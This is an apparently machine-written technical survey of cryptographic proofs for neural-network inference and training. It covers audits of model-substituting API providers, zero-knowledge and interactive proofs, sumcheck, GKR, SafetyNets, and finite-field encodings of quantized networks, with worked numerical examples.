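# Cryptographic proofs about model training and inference

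## The parties, the claims and the cryptographic tools

Cryptographic proofs about machine learning let whoever trains or runs a model convince someone else that the computation went as claimed, often without revealing the data or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The *prover* makes the claim, and the *verifier* checks it with much less work or information. The theory dates from the 1980s, and researchers have applied it to neural networks since 2017, starting with small ones. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves that one specific language model with 400 billion parameters generated one specific reply, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

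Such a proof is most plainly useful to a customer who pays for a large model through an API, an interface through which software sends prompts to a hosted model and gets replies. The customer receives little besides text, which a cheaper model may have written and which would probably still read like a competent answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways for a provider to save money: using a smaller model when the servers are busy, storing weights at lower precision than advertised (quantization), skipping layers, shortening the context, reducing the reasoning budget, or returning a cached answer to somebody else's similar question. An outside evaluator also has no confirmation that the model it tested is the one the public gets.

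### Audits of real endpoints

Researchers have tested commercial endpoints for this, and a fair number did not behave like the model on the label. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the matter as a statistical comparison of two samples. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several replies to each, and asks whether both piles of text could have come from one distribution. For two replies y and y′ to the same prompt, let k(y, y′) be the number of positions at which they agree. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is then

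MMD = (average k within the API's pile) + (average k within the reference pile) − 2 × (average k across the piles).

It is near zero when the distributions match. To judge whether a value is suspiciously large, the auditor can shuffle replies between the piles many times and count how often the shuffled piles give a value at least as large. In simulations with 25 prompts and ten replies per prompt, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a quantized or watermarked model, was 77.4%.

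In summer 2024 the same team ran the test on 31 endpoints from nine companies. Each test cost at most a dollar. Each endpoint offered one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes, and failed only if its outputs differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit version. Eleven failed, including every Perplexity endpoint in the sample. On one task, the outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as the outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. A failure doesn't show that a provider swapped the model, because quantization, a watermark or a badly implemented sampling setting would also shift the distribution. Liang co-founded Together AI, a provider in the sample that passed every test, as the paper discloses.

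The results are worse for resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the replies come from. They found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested eight models at each of three services, sending a fixed set of diagnostic queries and comparing the answers with a database of model fingerprints. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. At two resellers, "GPT-5" most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But one reseller's GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, so saving money can't explain every mismatch. On endpoints whose true model the team knew, the fingerprint raised a false alarm 3% of the time and missed 5% of swaps. At those rates, one would expect fewer than one false alarm among 24 endpoints, although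 the calibration covered only three kinds of swap. The fingerprint identified Gemini-2.5-flash as the right model at all three resellers, yet its accuracy there on medical exam questions was about 37%, against 84% at Google's own endpoint.

A provider can fairly easily hide that it has substituted a different model. Cai, Shi and colleagues simulated such providers in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). Classifiers they trained to distinguish a model's replies from those of its 8-bit copy did no better than chance. The test of Gao and colleagues lost nearly all its power when the simulated provider took only a fifth of its replies from the substitute model. Comparing API outputs with a local run also failed. Over 100 prompts with random sampling switched off, the API outputs never exactly matched those of the same model on the researchers' own machines, probably because of differences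 in GPU arithmetic and serving software.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, have since cut the price of an audit to between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. Their auditor sends 250 requests such as "pick a number from this set" and compares the frequencies of the answers with those from a trusted endpoint. They acknowledge that a reseller could recognise the probes and route them to the genuine model, and that the audit cannot distinguish a swapped model from other changes, such as a hidden prompt or an added tool. These audits are worth running at that price, but they describe an endpoint's average behaviour and cannot verify a particular reply. They also need a trusted reference, which for a closed model means the developer's own endpoint, so they cannot check the developer.

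### What one might want proved

The customer's question is one of several. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, sort the research into proofs of training, of testing (that a reported score comes from the stated model and test set) and of inference, which means running a trained model on an input. For customers, auditors and governments the claims of most interest are these:

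- This model gave this output for this input.
- These weights came from this training run, with the stated data and settings.
- The developer did, or did not, train on this data.
- The model that an auditor examined is the one the company now serves.

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's list of uses for FlashProve, which overlaps with these. The list includes helping outside evaluators who want to confirm which model they tested and regulators who want companies to serve only approved models. It adds detecting a compromised server.

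Trusted hardware, re-execution and statistical fingerprints can also provide assurance. Trusted hardware is a protected part of a chip that signs a statement of what code it ran, which shifts the customer's trust to the chip maker. Cai and colleagues measured a throughput loss of under 3% from using it on a busy server. In re-execution, another party repeats the computation and compares results. That party needs the weights, and the computation must give the same or nearly the same result each time. Statistical fingerprints, such as those in the audits above, take little computation but can be wrong or evaded. A cryptographic proof takes far more computation to produce, but *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that the proof's guarantee rests on cryptographic assumptions alone and that anyone can check it at any later time without the weights.

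### The computation behind the claim

A neural network's *forward pass*, the computation that turns an input into an output, alternates between multiplying a vector of numbers by a matrix of weights and applying a simple nonlinear function to the result, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, if the input is (2, 3) and the weight matrix has rows (1, −2) and (3, 1), the product is (1·2 − 2·3, 3·2 + 1·3) = (−4, 9). ReLU turns this into (0, 9), which goes on to the next layer. A language model does the same with matrices of thousands of rows and a few more elaborate functions, such as softmax, which converts scores into probabilities. The pass ends with a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. The serving software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs another pass.

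Training consists of many small corrections to the weights. Write θ for all the weights together. A *training step* runs the forward pass on a batch of examples, measures the error with a loss function L, computes the gradient of L (how the loss changes as each weight changes), and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ − η · ∇L(θ),

where η is the step size. Suppose a model has a single weight θ = 1 and predicts θx, and the training example is x = 2 with correct answer 6. The loss (θx − 6)² has gradient 2x(θx − 6) = −16. With η = 0.05 the new weight is 1.8, and the prediction moves from 2 to 3.6.

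The *trace* of one such run is the set of all its intermediate values. Proving that a model gave an output, or that a training step took place, means proving that a trace exists in which each value follows from the ones before it. Nearly all of the computation is addition and multiplication, which suit the proof systems well, but the nonlinear functions suit them much less.

### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

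Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs and zero knowledge in 1985. In a standard illustration, a verifier who cannot tell red from green holds two balls that look identical to him. The prover claims that their colours differ. The verifier hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped. If the colours differ, the prover answers correctly every time. If they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of passing twenty rounds is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. The verifier never learns which ball is red, because he knew each correct answer before he asked and could have written out the whole conversation alone.

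The three properties in that story have general definitions:

- *Completeness*: if the statement is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts, always or with probability very close to 1.
- *Soundness*: if the statement is false, then whatever the prover does, the verifier accepts with probability at most some small ε, the soundness error.
- *Zero knowledge*: for every verifier strategy there is an efficient program, the simulator, that knows only that the statement is true and yet produces conversations that nobody can tell from real ones. Whatever the verifier gets out of the real conversation, he could have got from the simulator.

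Designers of proof systems set numerical targets for these properties. Song asks for a soundness error of at most 2⁻⁴⁰ over the service's lifetime, and wants an honest provider to fail to produce a proof for at most one response in 2²⁰. For zero knowledge, designers must also decide what counts as public. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, according to Infobae. Song also aims to hide the number of layers, the hidden prompts and the hidden reasoning, and he notes that even a failure to produce a proof could leak information if it depends on secret values.

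Proofs about models usually need a stronger form of soundness. The claim "there exist weights for which this prompt gives this reply" is almost empty, because somebody could construct a network that returns that reply to every prompt. The verifier wants to know that the prover *holds* particular weights and a trace that fits them. *Knowledge soundness* requires that if a prover convinces the verifier with more than negligible probability, an efficient procedure with access to that prover's program could extract the secret values.

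### Finite fields and SNARKs

Most of these proofs work in a *finite field*. In the simplest case, this is the set of integers from 0 to p − 1, for a prime p, with every result reduced to its remainder modulo p. For p = 7, 5 + 4 = 2 and 3 × 5 = 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5. Division never needs rounding. Finite fields are useful mainly because two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. A verifier can therefore compare two polynomials at one random point of the field instead of comparing every coefficient, and will miss a difference with probability at most d/p.

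Arithmetic is faster modulo a small prime, so Solberg uses p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, about 2.1 billion, which lets each element fit in a machine word. But a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers already reaches 2²⁹, and a slightly longer calculation would exceed p and wrap around. An equation that holds modulo p but not over the ordinary integers would let a prover change the computation and still pass verification, so Solberg's system includes bounds on each value along with the equations. The field is also too small for random challenges, so he draws those from an extension with about 2¹²⁴ elements.

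To prove a computation in a field, the designer writes it as an arithmetic circuit C, which is a network of additions and multiplications. The circuit has a public input x and a secret input w, called the *witness*. The prover claims to know a w such that C(x, w) = 0. For a language model, x would hold the prompt and the reply, and w would hold the weights and the trace. Peng and colleagues describe a proof system for such claims as three algorithms. Key generation takes the circuit and outputs public parameters, proving takes x and w and outputs a proof π, and verification takes only x and π and outputs accept or reject.

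A *SNARK*, a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, is a system of this kind in which the proof is short and consists of a single message. "Argument" means that soundness holds only against provers who lack the computing power to break the underlying cryptography. A zkSNARK is a SNARK that is also zero-knowledge. Without that property, a succinct proof can reveal private information. Solberg's proofs reveal some values computed from the trace, and he estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights.

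### Commitments and Merkle trees

A prover could truthfully claim "I know weights that give this reply" and still choose new weights for every question. She therefore has to fix the weights beforehand with a *commitment*, a short value that she publishes once and that ties her to the data it was computed from.

The usual construction starts from a hash function H, which maps data of any length to a short string, typically 256 bits. Nobody should be able to find a *collision*, two different inputs with the same output. Ralph Merkle's tree, from the late 1970s, extends this to long lists. For four weights w₁ to w₄ the prover computes

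- h₁ = H(w₁), h₂ = H(w₂), h₃ = H(w₃), h₄ = H(w₄)
- h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
- R = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

and publishes only R, the root. To open the third weight later she sends w₃ together with h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier computes H(w₃), combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with that, and compares the result with R. Two extra hashes are enough for four values, and 32 are enough for four billion.

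To open a different value in the third position, she would need the verifier's calculation to start from that value and still end at R. The honest calculation also ends at R, so at some step two different inputs must have given the same hash. Such a pair of inputs is a collision, so cheating is as hard as finding a collision.

A plain Merkle tree binds the prover to her data but doesn't necessarily keep it secret. If each weight takes one of only sixteen values, as in a 4-bit model, anyone who sees h₄ can find w₄ by hashing all sixteen. A *hiding* commitment prevents this by mixing a fresh random string, called a salt, into each leaf, as Song's design does. Solberg deliberately omits the salts because his system is for open models, and without them anyone can recompute the root from the published weights and check that it belongs to the right model. When the weights are closed, the root alone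 doesn't show which model was committed to, so a customer needs further evidence, such as confirmation from an auditor who examined the model under that same commitment.

### Removing the conversation

Interactive proofs work because the prover cannot predict the verifier's random challenges. They are awkward for an API with millions of customers, because a recorded conversation convinces only someone who knows that the challenges were random. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir removed the need for interaction by having the prover compute each challenge herself, as a hash of the statement and every message she has sent so far. She cannot know the challenge until she has fixed those messages, and anyone can recompute the hash afterwards. Researchers usually argue that the method is secure by treating the hash as a perfectly random function, and some attacks have exploited the difference between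 that ideal and real hash functions.

The prover does gain one advantage when a hash function replaces a live verifier. A live verifier would notice if she failed and asked to start again, but with a hash function she can alter some detail and retry in private as often as her computing power allows. Designers compensate by making each attempt to cheat much less likely to succeed. In Song's system, the provider commits to the trace of a reply with a Merkle root, and the hash then picks which blocks of the computation the provider must prove correct. If bad blocks account for half the computational work, each random pick misses them with probability 1/2, and 105 picks all miss them with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider who makes 2⁶⁴ attempts therefore succeeds with probability at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹. This guarantee covers only a provider who corrupts at least half the computation. To catch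 one who corrupts a tenth of it with the same confidence, the system must make 691 picks, and the work of proving grows roughly in proportion.

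## Interactive proofs and the first verified neural networks, 1985 to 2017

### Freivalds' check

Song's random picks would probably miss a single wrong number. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much better check for matrix products, which make up most of a neural network's computation. His check catches one wrong entry about as reliably as it catches a thousand.

Freivalds' verifier checks a claim that C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B. It picks a random vector x and compares Cx with A(Bx), which takes three matrix-vector products, or 3n² multiplications. Computing AB by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. For n = 1,024, the verifier needs about 3 million multiplications instead of 1.1 billion.

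Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), with all arithmetic modulo 101. The true product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the claimed product C has 51 instead of 50, and the verifier draws the random vector x = (1, 10). Then Bx = (65, 87) and A(Bx) = (37, 38), but Cx = (37, 48), so the verifier rejects C. Cx and A(Bx) differ by the second entry of x, so the verifier misses the error only if that entry is 0, which happens with probability 1/101. More generally, if C is wrong anywhere modulo a prime p, some row of C − AB is nonzero. Multiplying that row by a random vector gives zero with probability exactly 1/p, so the verifier misses the error with probability at most 1/p.

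The verifier has to hold all three matrices, though. A neural network multiplies one matrix after another, so the prover would have to send the result of every layer, and the verifier would have to read every result. Interactive proofs let the verifier check the intermediate results without receiving them.

### Multilinear extensions

The first step is to turn a table of numbers into a polynomial. Label the entries of the table with bits, so that a table with four entries becomes a function f(x, y) whose inputs are 0 or 1. Its *multilinear extension*, written f̃, is the only polynomial with degree at most one in each variable that agrees with f on those inputs:

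f̃(x, y) = (1 − x)(1 − y)·f(0,0) + (1 − x)y·f(0,1) + x(1 − y)·f(1,0) + xy·f(1,1).

At x = y = 1, every term except the last is zero, so the formula returns f(1,1). x and y can also take any other value in the field, and at a point such as (3, 5) the result combines all four entries. Identifying an entry in a matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns takes ten bits for the row and ten for the column, so the matrix's extension has 20 variables.

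Changing a single entry of the table changes the extension almost everywhere. The d/p bound for polynomials in one variable also holds for polynomials in several variables, where d is the total degree (20 for that matrix). So the verifier can compare two enormous matrices by comparing the values of their extensions at the same random point. If the verifier has never seen a table, he needs the prover's help to find that value.

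### Sumcheck, round by round

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan supplied the tool in a paper whose journal version appeared in 1992. In their sumcheck protocol, the prover claims that a polynomial g in v variables adds up to H over all 2ᵛ ways of setting its variables to 0 or 1. The verifier could compute g at one point but cannot afford to do so at 2ᵛ points. They proceed as follows:

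1. The prover sends a polynomial in one variable, g₁(X). She claims that it is the sum of g over all settings of the other variables, with the first variable left open as X.
2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = H and that the degree of g₁ isn't too high. He then picks a random field element r₁ and sends it to her.
3. The claim is now that the remaining sum, with the first variable fixed at r₁, equals g₁(r₁). This sum has half as many terms. The two repeat the procedure for the second variable, and so on.
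4. When every variable has a random value, the verifier computes g(r₁, …, rᵥ) himself and compares it with the prover's last polynomial at rᵥ.

The same steps work with two variables. Let g(x, y) = x² + 4xy + 3y, again modulo 101. Its values when x and y are each 0 or 1 are 0, 3, 1 and 8, so their sum H is 12. The prover sends g₁(X) = 2X² + 4X + 3, and the verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 3 + 9 = 12. The verifier then picks r₁ = 10 and computes g₁(10) = 243, which is 41 modulo 101. The prover sends g₂(X) = g(10, X) = 100 + 43X, and the verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 243, which matches g₁(10). Finally, the verifier picks r₂ = 7 and finds that g₂(7) = 401, which is 98 modulo 101. The verifier computes g(10, 7) without the prover's help and also gets 98.

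If the claimed sum H is false, the prover cannot send the true g₁, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to the true sum, not H. She must send a different polynomial of degree at most d. Unless r₁ is one of the few points where the two polynomials agree, she starts the second round with another false claim. The same happens in every round until the verifier checks the last claim directly. Over v rounds, her chance of going undetected is at most vd/p.

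For a sum of about a million (2²⁰) terms, with a polynomial of degree 2 in each variable, the protocol takes 20 rounds and the prover sends 60 field elements. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, a prime that makes modular arithmetic fast, the soundness error is below 2⁻⁵⁵. This bound doesn't rely on cryptography, so it holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

### A matrix product modulo 101

The entry of a product D = AB in row i and column j is the sum of AᵢₖBₖⱼ over k. Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, uses the fact that the extensions obey the same rule at every point:

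D̃(x, y) = Σₖ Ã(x, k)·B̃(k, y), where k runs over bit strings.

Both sides have degree at most one in each variable of x and y, and they agree whenever x and y are bits, so they are the same polynomial. The right-hand side is a sum over bits, so sumcheck can handle it.

For the 2 × 2 matrices above, x, y and k are one bit each, and sumcheck takes a single round. The prover sends the product, and the verifier picks the random point (3, 5). From the claimed product he computes

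D̃(3, 5) = 8·19 − 10·22 − 12·43 + 15·50 = 166, which is 65 modulo 101.

The prover must now justify that number. At x = 3, the two rows of A combine into −2·(1, 2) + 3·(3, 4) = (7, 8), so Ã(3, k) = 7 + k. At y = 5, the columns of B combine into (10, 12), so B̃(k, 5) = 10 + 2k. She sends their product, (7 + k)(10 + 2k) = 70 + 24k + 2k². Its values at 0 and 1 are 70 and 96, which add up to 166, or 65 modulo 101, matching her claim. The verifier then picks a random k, say 10. Her polynomial gives 510, which is 5 modulo 101, and he gets the same value from A and B, since 17 × 30 = 510.

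If the prover changes the 50 in the claimed product to 51, the verifier's calculation from that product gives 181, which is 80 modulo 101. If she sends the honest polynomial, its values at k = 0 and k = 1 still add up to 65, so he rejects immediately. To pass this check, she must send a false polynomial whose values add up to 80, such as 70 + 39k + 2k². The verifier then rejects at k = 10, where her polynomial gives 54 but he computes 5.

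Even with a cleverer choice of polynomial, she would have at most a 2/101 chance of escaping detection at this step, because two different quadratics agree at no more than two of the 101 possible values of k. She also escapes if the first random point hides the error. The false entry adds xy to the extension, and xy is zero at the 201 of 10,201 points where x or y is 0. Her total chance of escaping is therefore at most about 3.9%. A modulus of 101 is convenient for working by hand but far too small in practice. At p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the same cheat would succeed with probability about 2⁻⁵⁹.

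### The GKR protocol

Adi Shamir used sumcheck to show that the problems with efficient interactive proofs are exactly those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, as Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler (2011) recount in *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs*. This theoretical result was of little use to anyone selling computation, because the honest prover's running time grew faster than any polynomial, even for easy problems.

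Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum made the honest prover efficient in *Delegating Computation* (2017), the full version of a paper they first presented in 2008. Their protocol, known as GKR, applies to layered arithmetic circuits, in which each gate adds or multiplies two values from the previous layer. The prover announces the output, and the protocol works backwards to the input, one layer at a time.

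Number the layers from the output, and let Ṽᵢ be the multilinear extension of the gate values in layer i. Each gate value depends on two values in layer i + 1, so

Ṽᵢ(z) = Σ over a, b of [ add(z, a, b)·(Ṽᵢ₊₁(a) + Ṽᵢ₊₁(b)) + mult(z, a, b)·Ṽᵢ₊₁(a)·Ṽᵢ₊₁(b) ].

Here *add* and *mult* are the extensions of two wiring tables. The table for *add* has a 1 wherever gate z adds gates a and b, the table for *mult* has a 1 wherever z multiplies them, and all other entries are 0. A claim about Ṽᵢ at one point is therefore a claim about a sum, which sumcheck reduces to claims about Ṽᵢ₊₁ at two random points. The verifier merges these into one claim by asking for the values of Ṽᵢ₊₁ along the line through both points and picking a random point on that line. He repeats this for each layer, without seeing the intermediate gate values, until he has a single claim about the extension of the input. He knows the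 input, so he can evaluate its extension himself.

For a circuit with S gates, d layers and an input of length n, the communication is d times a polynomial in log S, and the verifier's running time is n times a polynomial in d and log S. Doubling the number of layers doubles the communication, while doubling the width of a layer adds only a few rounds to its sumcheck. Neural networks suit the protocol fairly well because they have relatively few, very wide layers. Their wiring is also regular, which makes it easier for the verifier to evaluate the wiring polynomials. For an irregular circuit, the verifier may need a preprocessing step that takes as long as the computation itself, though it may be possible to spread that work over many runs.

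The GKR prover was efficient in theory, but a direct implementation can take time proportional to S³ for a circuit of size S. Cormode and colleagues reduced this to S log S. In *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs*, Thaler, Roberts and colleagues (2012) moved the work to GPUs. They noted that GKR saves the verifier time even on a single computation, whereas a competing system did so only for batches of several dozen. Thaler then removed the log S factor for regular circuits. His prover was at least 200 times faster than that of Cormode and colleagues, and took less than ten times as long as a program that evaluates the same circuit without producing a proof.

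### Thaler's protocol for matrix products

A factor of nearly ten is still a large overhead for a cloud provider. A circuit is also an inefficient way to describe a matrix product. For n = 1,024, the circuit has about a billion multiplication gates, and the GKR prover may have to store every gate's value. Thaler therefore dropped the circuit for matrix multiplication and applied sumcheck once, directly to the formula in the worked example.

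The example also shows why the proof adds little work for the prover. After computing the product by any method, the prover combines the rows of A into one vector, (7, 8) above, and the columns of B into another, (10, 12). For n × n matrices, this takes work proportional to n². The sumcheck then involves only these two vectors of length n. If the multiplication takes time T(n), the prover's total time is T(n) plus a multiple of n², and the second term becomes negligible for large matrices.

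| Matrix size | Ordinary multiplication | Multiplication in the field | Extra time for the proof | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 2.17 s | 9.11 s | 0.03 s | 0.67 s |
| 2,048 × 2,048 | 18.23 s | 73.65 s | 0.13 s | 2.89 s |

In Thaler's measurements, the extra time for proving is about 1% of the time ordinary integer multiplication takes by the schoolbook method. A tuned library would multiply much faster, so the proving time would be a larger share. The table also shows that multiplying in the field took about four times as long as multiplying ordinary integers, before any proving. A figure for "prover overhead" can leave out this extra time.

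Freivalds' check takes just as little computation for one product, and its prover does nothing beyond the multiplication. Thaler's protocol is better for a chain of products. It ends with claims about à and B̃ at random points, and if B is itself the product of two earlier matrices, the verifier can check the claim about B̃ by running the protocol again, without needing B. To check a matrix raised to the power 2ᵏ by repeated squaring, Freivalds' verifier must receive all k intermediate matrices, while Thaler's receives only the final one and a number of field elements proportional to k log n. Thaler also gives a protocol for the diameter of a network, the greatest distance between any two of its points. For a network with a million points, the prover sends kilobytes instead of a matrix with 10¹² entries.

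### SafetyNets

A neural network is also a chain of matrix products, but with a nonlinear function after each. In *SafetyNets*, Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) built what they believed was the first system for verifying neural networks run on an untrusted cloud server. They used a polynomial as the nonlinear function, squaring each number instead of applying ReLU. They also added up the values in each small region instead of keeping only the largest, as many image networks do.

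The client sends a batch of inputs, and the server returns the numbers that go into the final softmax. The client can compute the softmax itself, so the proof doesn't have to cover it. The client evaluates the extension of the returned numbers at a random point and runs Thaler's protocol for the last matrix product. That leaves two claims to check, one about the last weight matrix and one about the squared values that entered the product. The client knows the weights, so it checks the first claim directly. A second sumcheck turns the claim about the squared values into one about the values before squaring, which are the output of the previous matrix product. The process repeats back to the inputs. If the server's result for even one input is wrong, the client rejects the whole batch.

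Trained networks use fractions, so Ghodsi and colleagues multiplied inputs and weights by constants and rounded the results to integers. Larger constants preserve more precision but make the numbers grow faster, and the numbers must stay within the range of the field. On handwritten digits with random backgrounds, raising both constants from 4 to 16 cut the validation error from 18.8% to 3.6% but increased the largest number in the network from 4 × 10⁸ to 1.3 × 10¹⁵. With both constants at 64, the largest number would have been over 10²¹, too large for p = 2⁶¹ − 1.

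In their tests, the networks with squares did about as well as the same networks with ReLU, though training them required limiting the size of the gradients. After rounding, the test error was 0.63% on MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits), 4.67% on the digits with random backgrounds, and 25.7% on TIMIT (a speech recognition task). The TIMIT accuracy in the paper's abstract is 75.22%, slightly higher than the 74.3% this error implies, perhaps because it refers to the network before rounding. Ghodsi and colleagues also call the results state of the art in the abstract, which is generous, since they cite errors of 0.45% on MNIST from a method that SafetyNets couldn't support and 18.5% on TIMIT from a group of nine networks.

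They measured the running time on a laptop processor with the speech network, which has three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons and about 12 million weights. Proving added 5% to the server's time. For batches of 256 to 2,048 inputs, the client's check was between 8 and 82 times faster than running the network, and the two sides exchanged less than 8 kilobytes for the proof. The client gains more from larger batches because he has to go through all the weights only once per batch, whatever its size. The chance of missing an error was below 2⁻³⁰. The baseline for the 5% is the same network in finite-field arithmetic, which nobody would normally use to run it, and Thaler's measurements suggest that the arithmetic alone could slow the server several times over.

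SafetyNets could not hide the weights, so a company that wanted to keep its model secret could not use it. The messages in plain sumcheck are partial sums over the secret values, and *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) points out that these give the verifier information he could not in general compute himself. The verifier also needs the weights for his last check at each layer. Researchers have since combined sumcheck with commitments, which solves both problems, according to the standards group ZKProof (2020). The prover commits to the weights once and later proves the value of their extension at the random point, without opening the rest of the commitment. Bagad, Domb and Thaler note in *The Sum-Check Protocol over Fields of Small Characteristic* that sumcheck now underlies the SNARKs with the fastest known provers.

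SafetyNets also didn't hide the client's data from the server. Ghodsi and colleagues compared it with CryptoNets, which runs a network on encrypted inputs but doesn't prove that the answer is right. They estimated that CryptoNets took about 600 seconds of the client's time for 4,096 digit images, compared with less than ten for SafetyNets.

The network also could not use ReLU, sigmoid or max pooling, and could use softmax only at the end, so a customer could not have an existing model verified. Squaring roughly doubles the number of digits at each layer, so ten layers would turn a 10-bit number into one of about 10,000 bits. The four-layer speech network already needed the prime 2¹²⁷ − 1. A deep network has to round its numbers along the way, and no low-degree polynomial computes rounding or ReLU. Later systems prove both by looking values up in a fixed table.

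## Turning neural networks into finite-field circuits, 2018 to 2024

### Integers in place of real numbers

Between 2018 and 2024, researchers learned to express nearly every step of an ordinary neural network as equations in a finite field, including the steps that SafetyNets had to leave out. They first had to represent the network's numbers as elements of the field.

Networks normally compute in floating point, which stores each number as a group of digits and an exponent. To add two numbers, a processor shifts one of them until the exponents match, adds the digits and rounds the result. A field has no shifting or rounding, so each floating-point addition would take many extra equations. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) avoids this with *quantization*, which engineers already used to make networks run faster. An 8-bit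 integer q stands for the real number (q − z)·s, where the zero point z and the scale s are usually the same for a whole layer. With z = 10 and s = 0.05, the integers from 0 to 255 cover the range from −0.5 to 12.25, and 30 stands for 1. The scale is also a real number, so Kang and colleagues replace it with a fraction of two integers, which slightly reduces accuracy.

Multiplication changes the scale. Suppose that s = 1/16 and z = 0, so that 13 stands for 0.8125 and 27 for 1.6875. Their product, 351, counts in units of 1/256. To return to units of 1/16, the prover must divide by 16 and round, and since 351/16 = 21.9375, the right answer is 22. A circuit can't round, but it can check a result that the prover supplies. She gives a quotient c and a remainder r that satisfy

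351 + 8 = 16c + r.

Adding 8, half the divisor, makes the quotient round to the nearest integer instead of always down. The correct values are c = 22 and r = 7. But c = 23 and r = −9 also satisfy the equation, and −9 is a valid field element (it is p − 9). The prover could therefore claim any quotient and compute a remainder to match. To prevent this, she must also prove that r lies between 0 and 15, which is called a *range check*. One way is to supply four values b₀ to b₃ with r = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃ and b(1 − b) = 0 for each. Only 0 and 1 satisfy the last equation, so r must lie between 0 and 15.

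### When an equation wraps around

Over the integers, if r must lie between 0 and 15, the equation 16c + r = 359 holds only for c = 22. In a field such as the integers modulo p = 10,007, every element can be divided by 16, so each of the sixteen values of r has its own quotient c. The prover can choose r = 6 and c = 5,651, for which 16c + r = 90,422 = 359 + 9 × 10,007. The equation then holds modulo p although it is false over the integers. A range check requiring c to lie between 0 and 255 prevents this, because 16c + r is then at most 4,095 and can equal 359 modulo p only if it equals 359 over the integers.

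A larger prime makes ordinary sums safe, but that second check is still needed. Kang and colleagues use a 254-bit prime, which is far larger than any sum of 8-bit products. In Solberg's 31-bit field, long dot products come within a factor of four of p, and the denominator of a softmax over 2²⁰ tokens reaches 2³⁰, about half of p.

If a circuit is missing a range check, an honest prover's proofs still pass verification, so ordinary testing may never expose the gap. Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024) say in *ZKML* that making sure a circuit matches the original computation is a major concern for all zkSNARKs, and they don't attempt to prove this formally for their own system.

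### ReLU and lookup tables

ReLU depends on the sign of a number, but field elements have no sign, so by convention small elements count as positive and those just below p as negative. For x between −128 and 127, the prover can supply the eight bits of x + 128. The top bit is 1 exactly when x is zero or positive, so ReLU(x) is the top bit times x. If x = 22, then x + 128 = 150, or 10010110 in binary, and the output is 22. If x = −38, then x + 128 = 90, or 01011010, and the output is 0. This takes eight equations to check that each bit is 0 or 1, one to check that the bits represent x + 128, and one for the final product.

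A *lookup argument* does the same job with a table. The designer lists every input next to its output, and the prover shows that each pair (x, y) in her trace is a row of the table. The method works for any function of one number, and a table of the numbers 0 to 15 serves as a range check. To handle pairs, the verifier picks a random β and treats (x, y) as the single number x + βy.

Solberg traces lookup arguments to Plookup, which Ariel Gabizon and Zachary Williamson published in 2020. Suppose the table is 0, 1, 2, 3 and the prover looked up 2, 0 and 2. The prover merges the two lists in the table's order and commits to the result: 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3. Each pair of neighbours in the merged list should be either a step in the table, such as (0, 1), or a repeated value, such as (2, 2). Every table step should occur once, and every looked-up value should add one repeat. A value outside the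 table would create a pair that is neither. The verifier compares the actual pairs with the expected ones by combining each collection into a single product, evaluated at random challenges.

LogUp, which Ulrich Haböck introduced in 2022, does without the sorted list. The prover commits only to a count m(v) for each table entry v, which says how often she looked it up. For looked-up values a₁ to a_N, the verifier checks at a random point Z that

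1/(Z − a₁) + … + 1/(Z − a_N) = Σ m(v)/(Z − v), summed over the table.

In the example, the left side is 2/(Z − 2) + 1/Z, so the counts are 2 for the entry 2 and 1 for the entry 0. If she had looked up 5, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 5), which no choice of counts can reproduce for more than a few values of Z. She has to commit to the counts before she learns Z, because otherwise she could solve for counts that make the two sides equal at that value.

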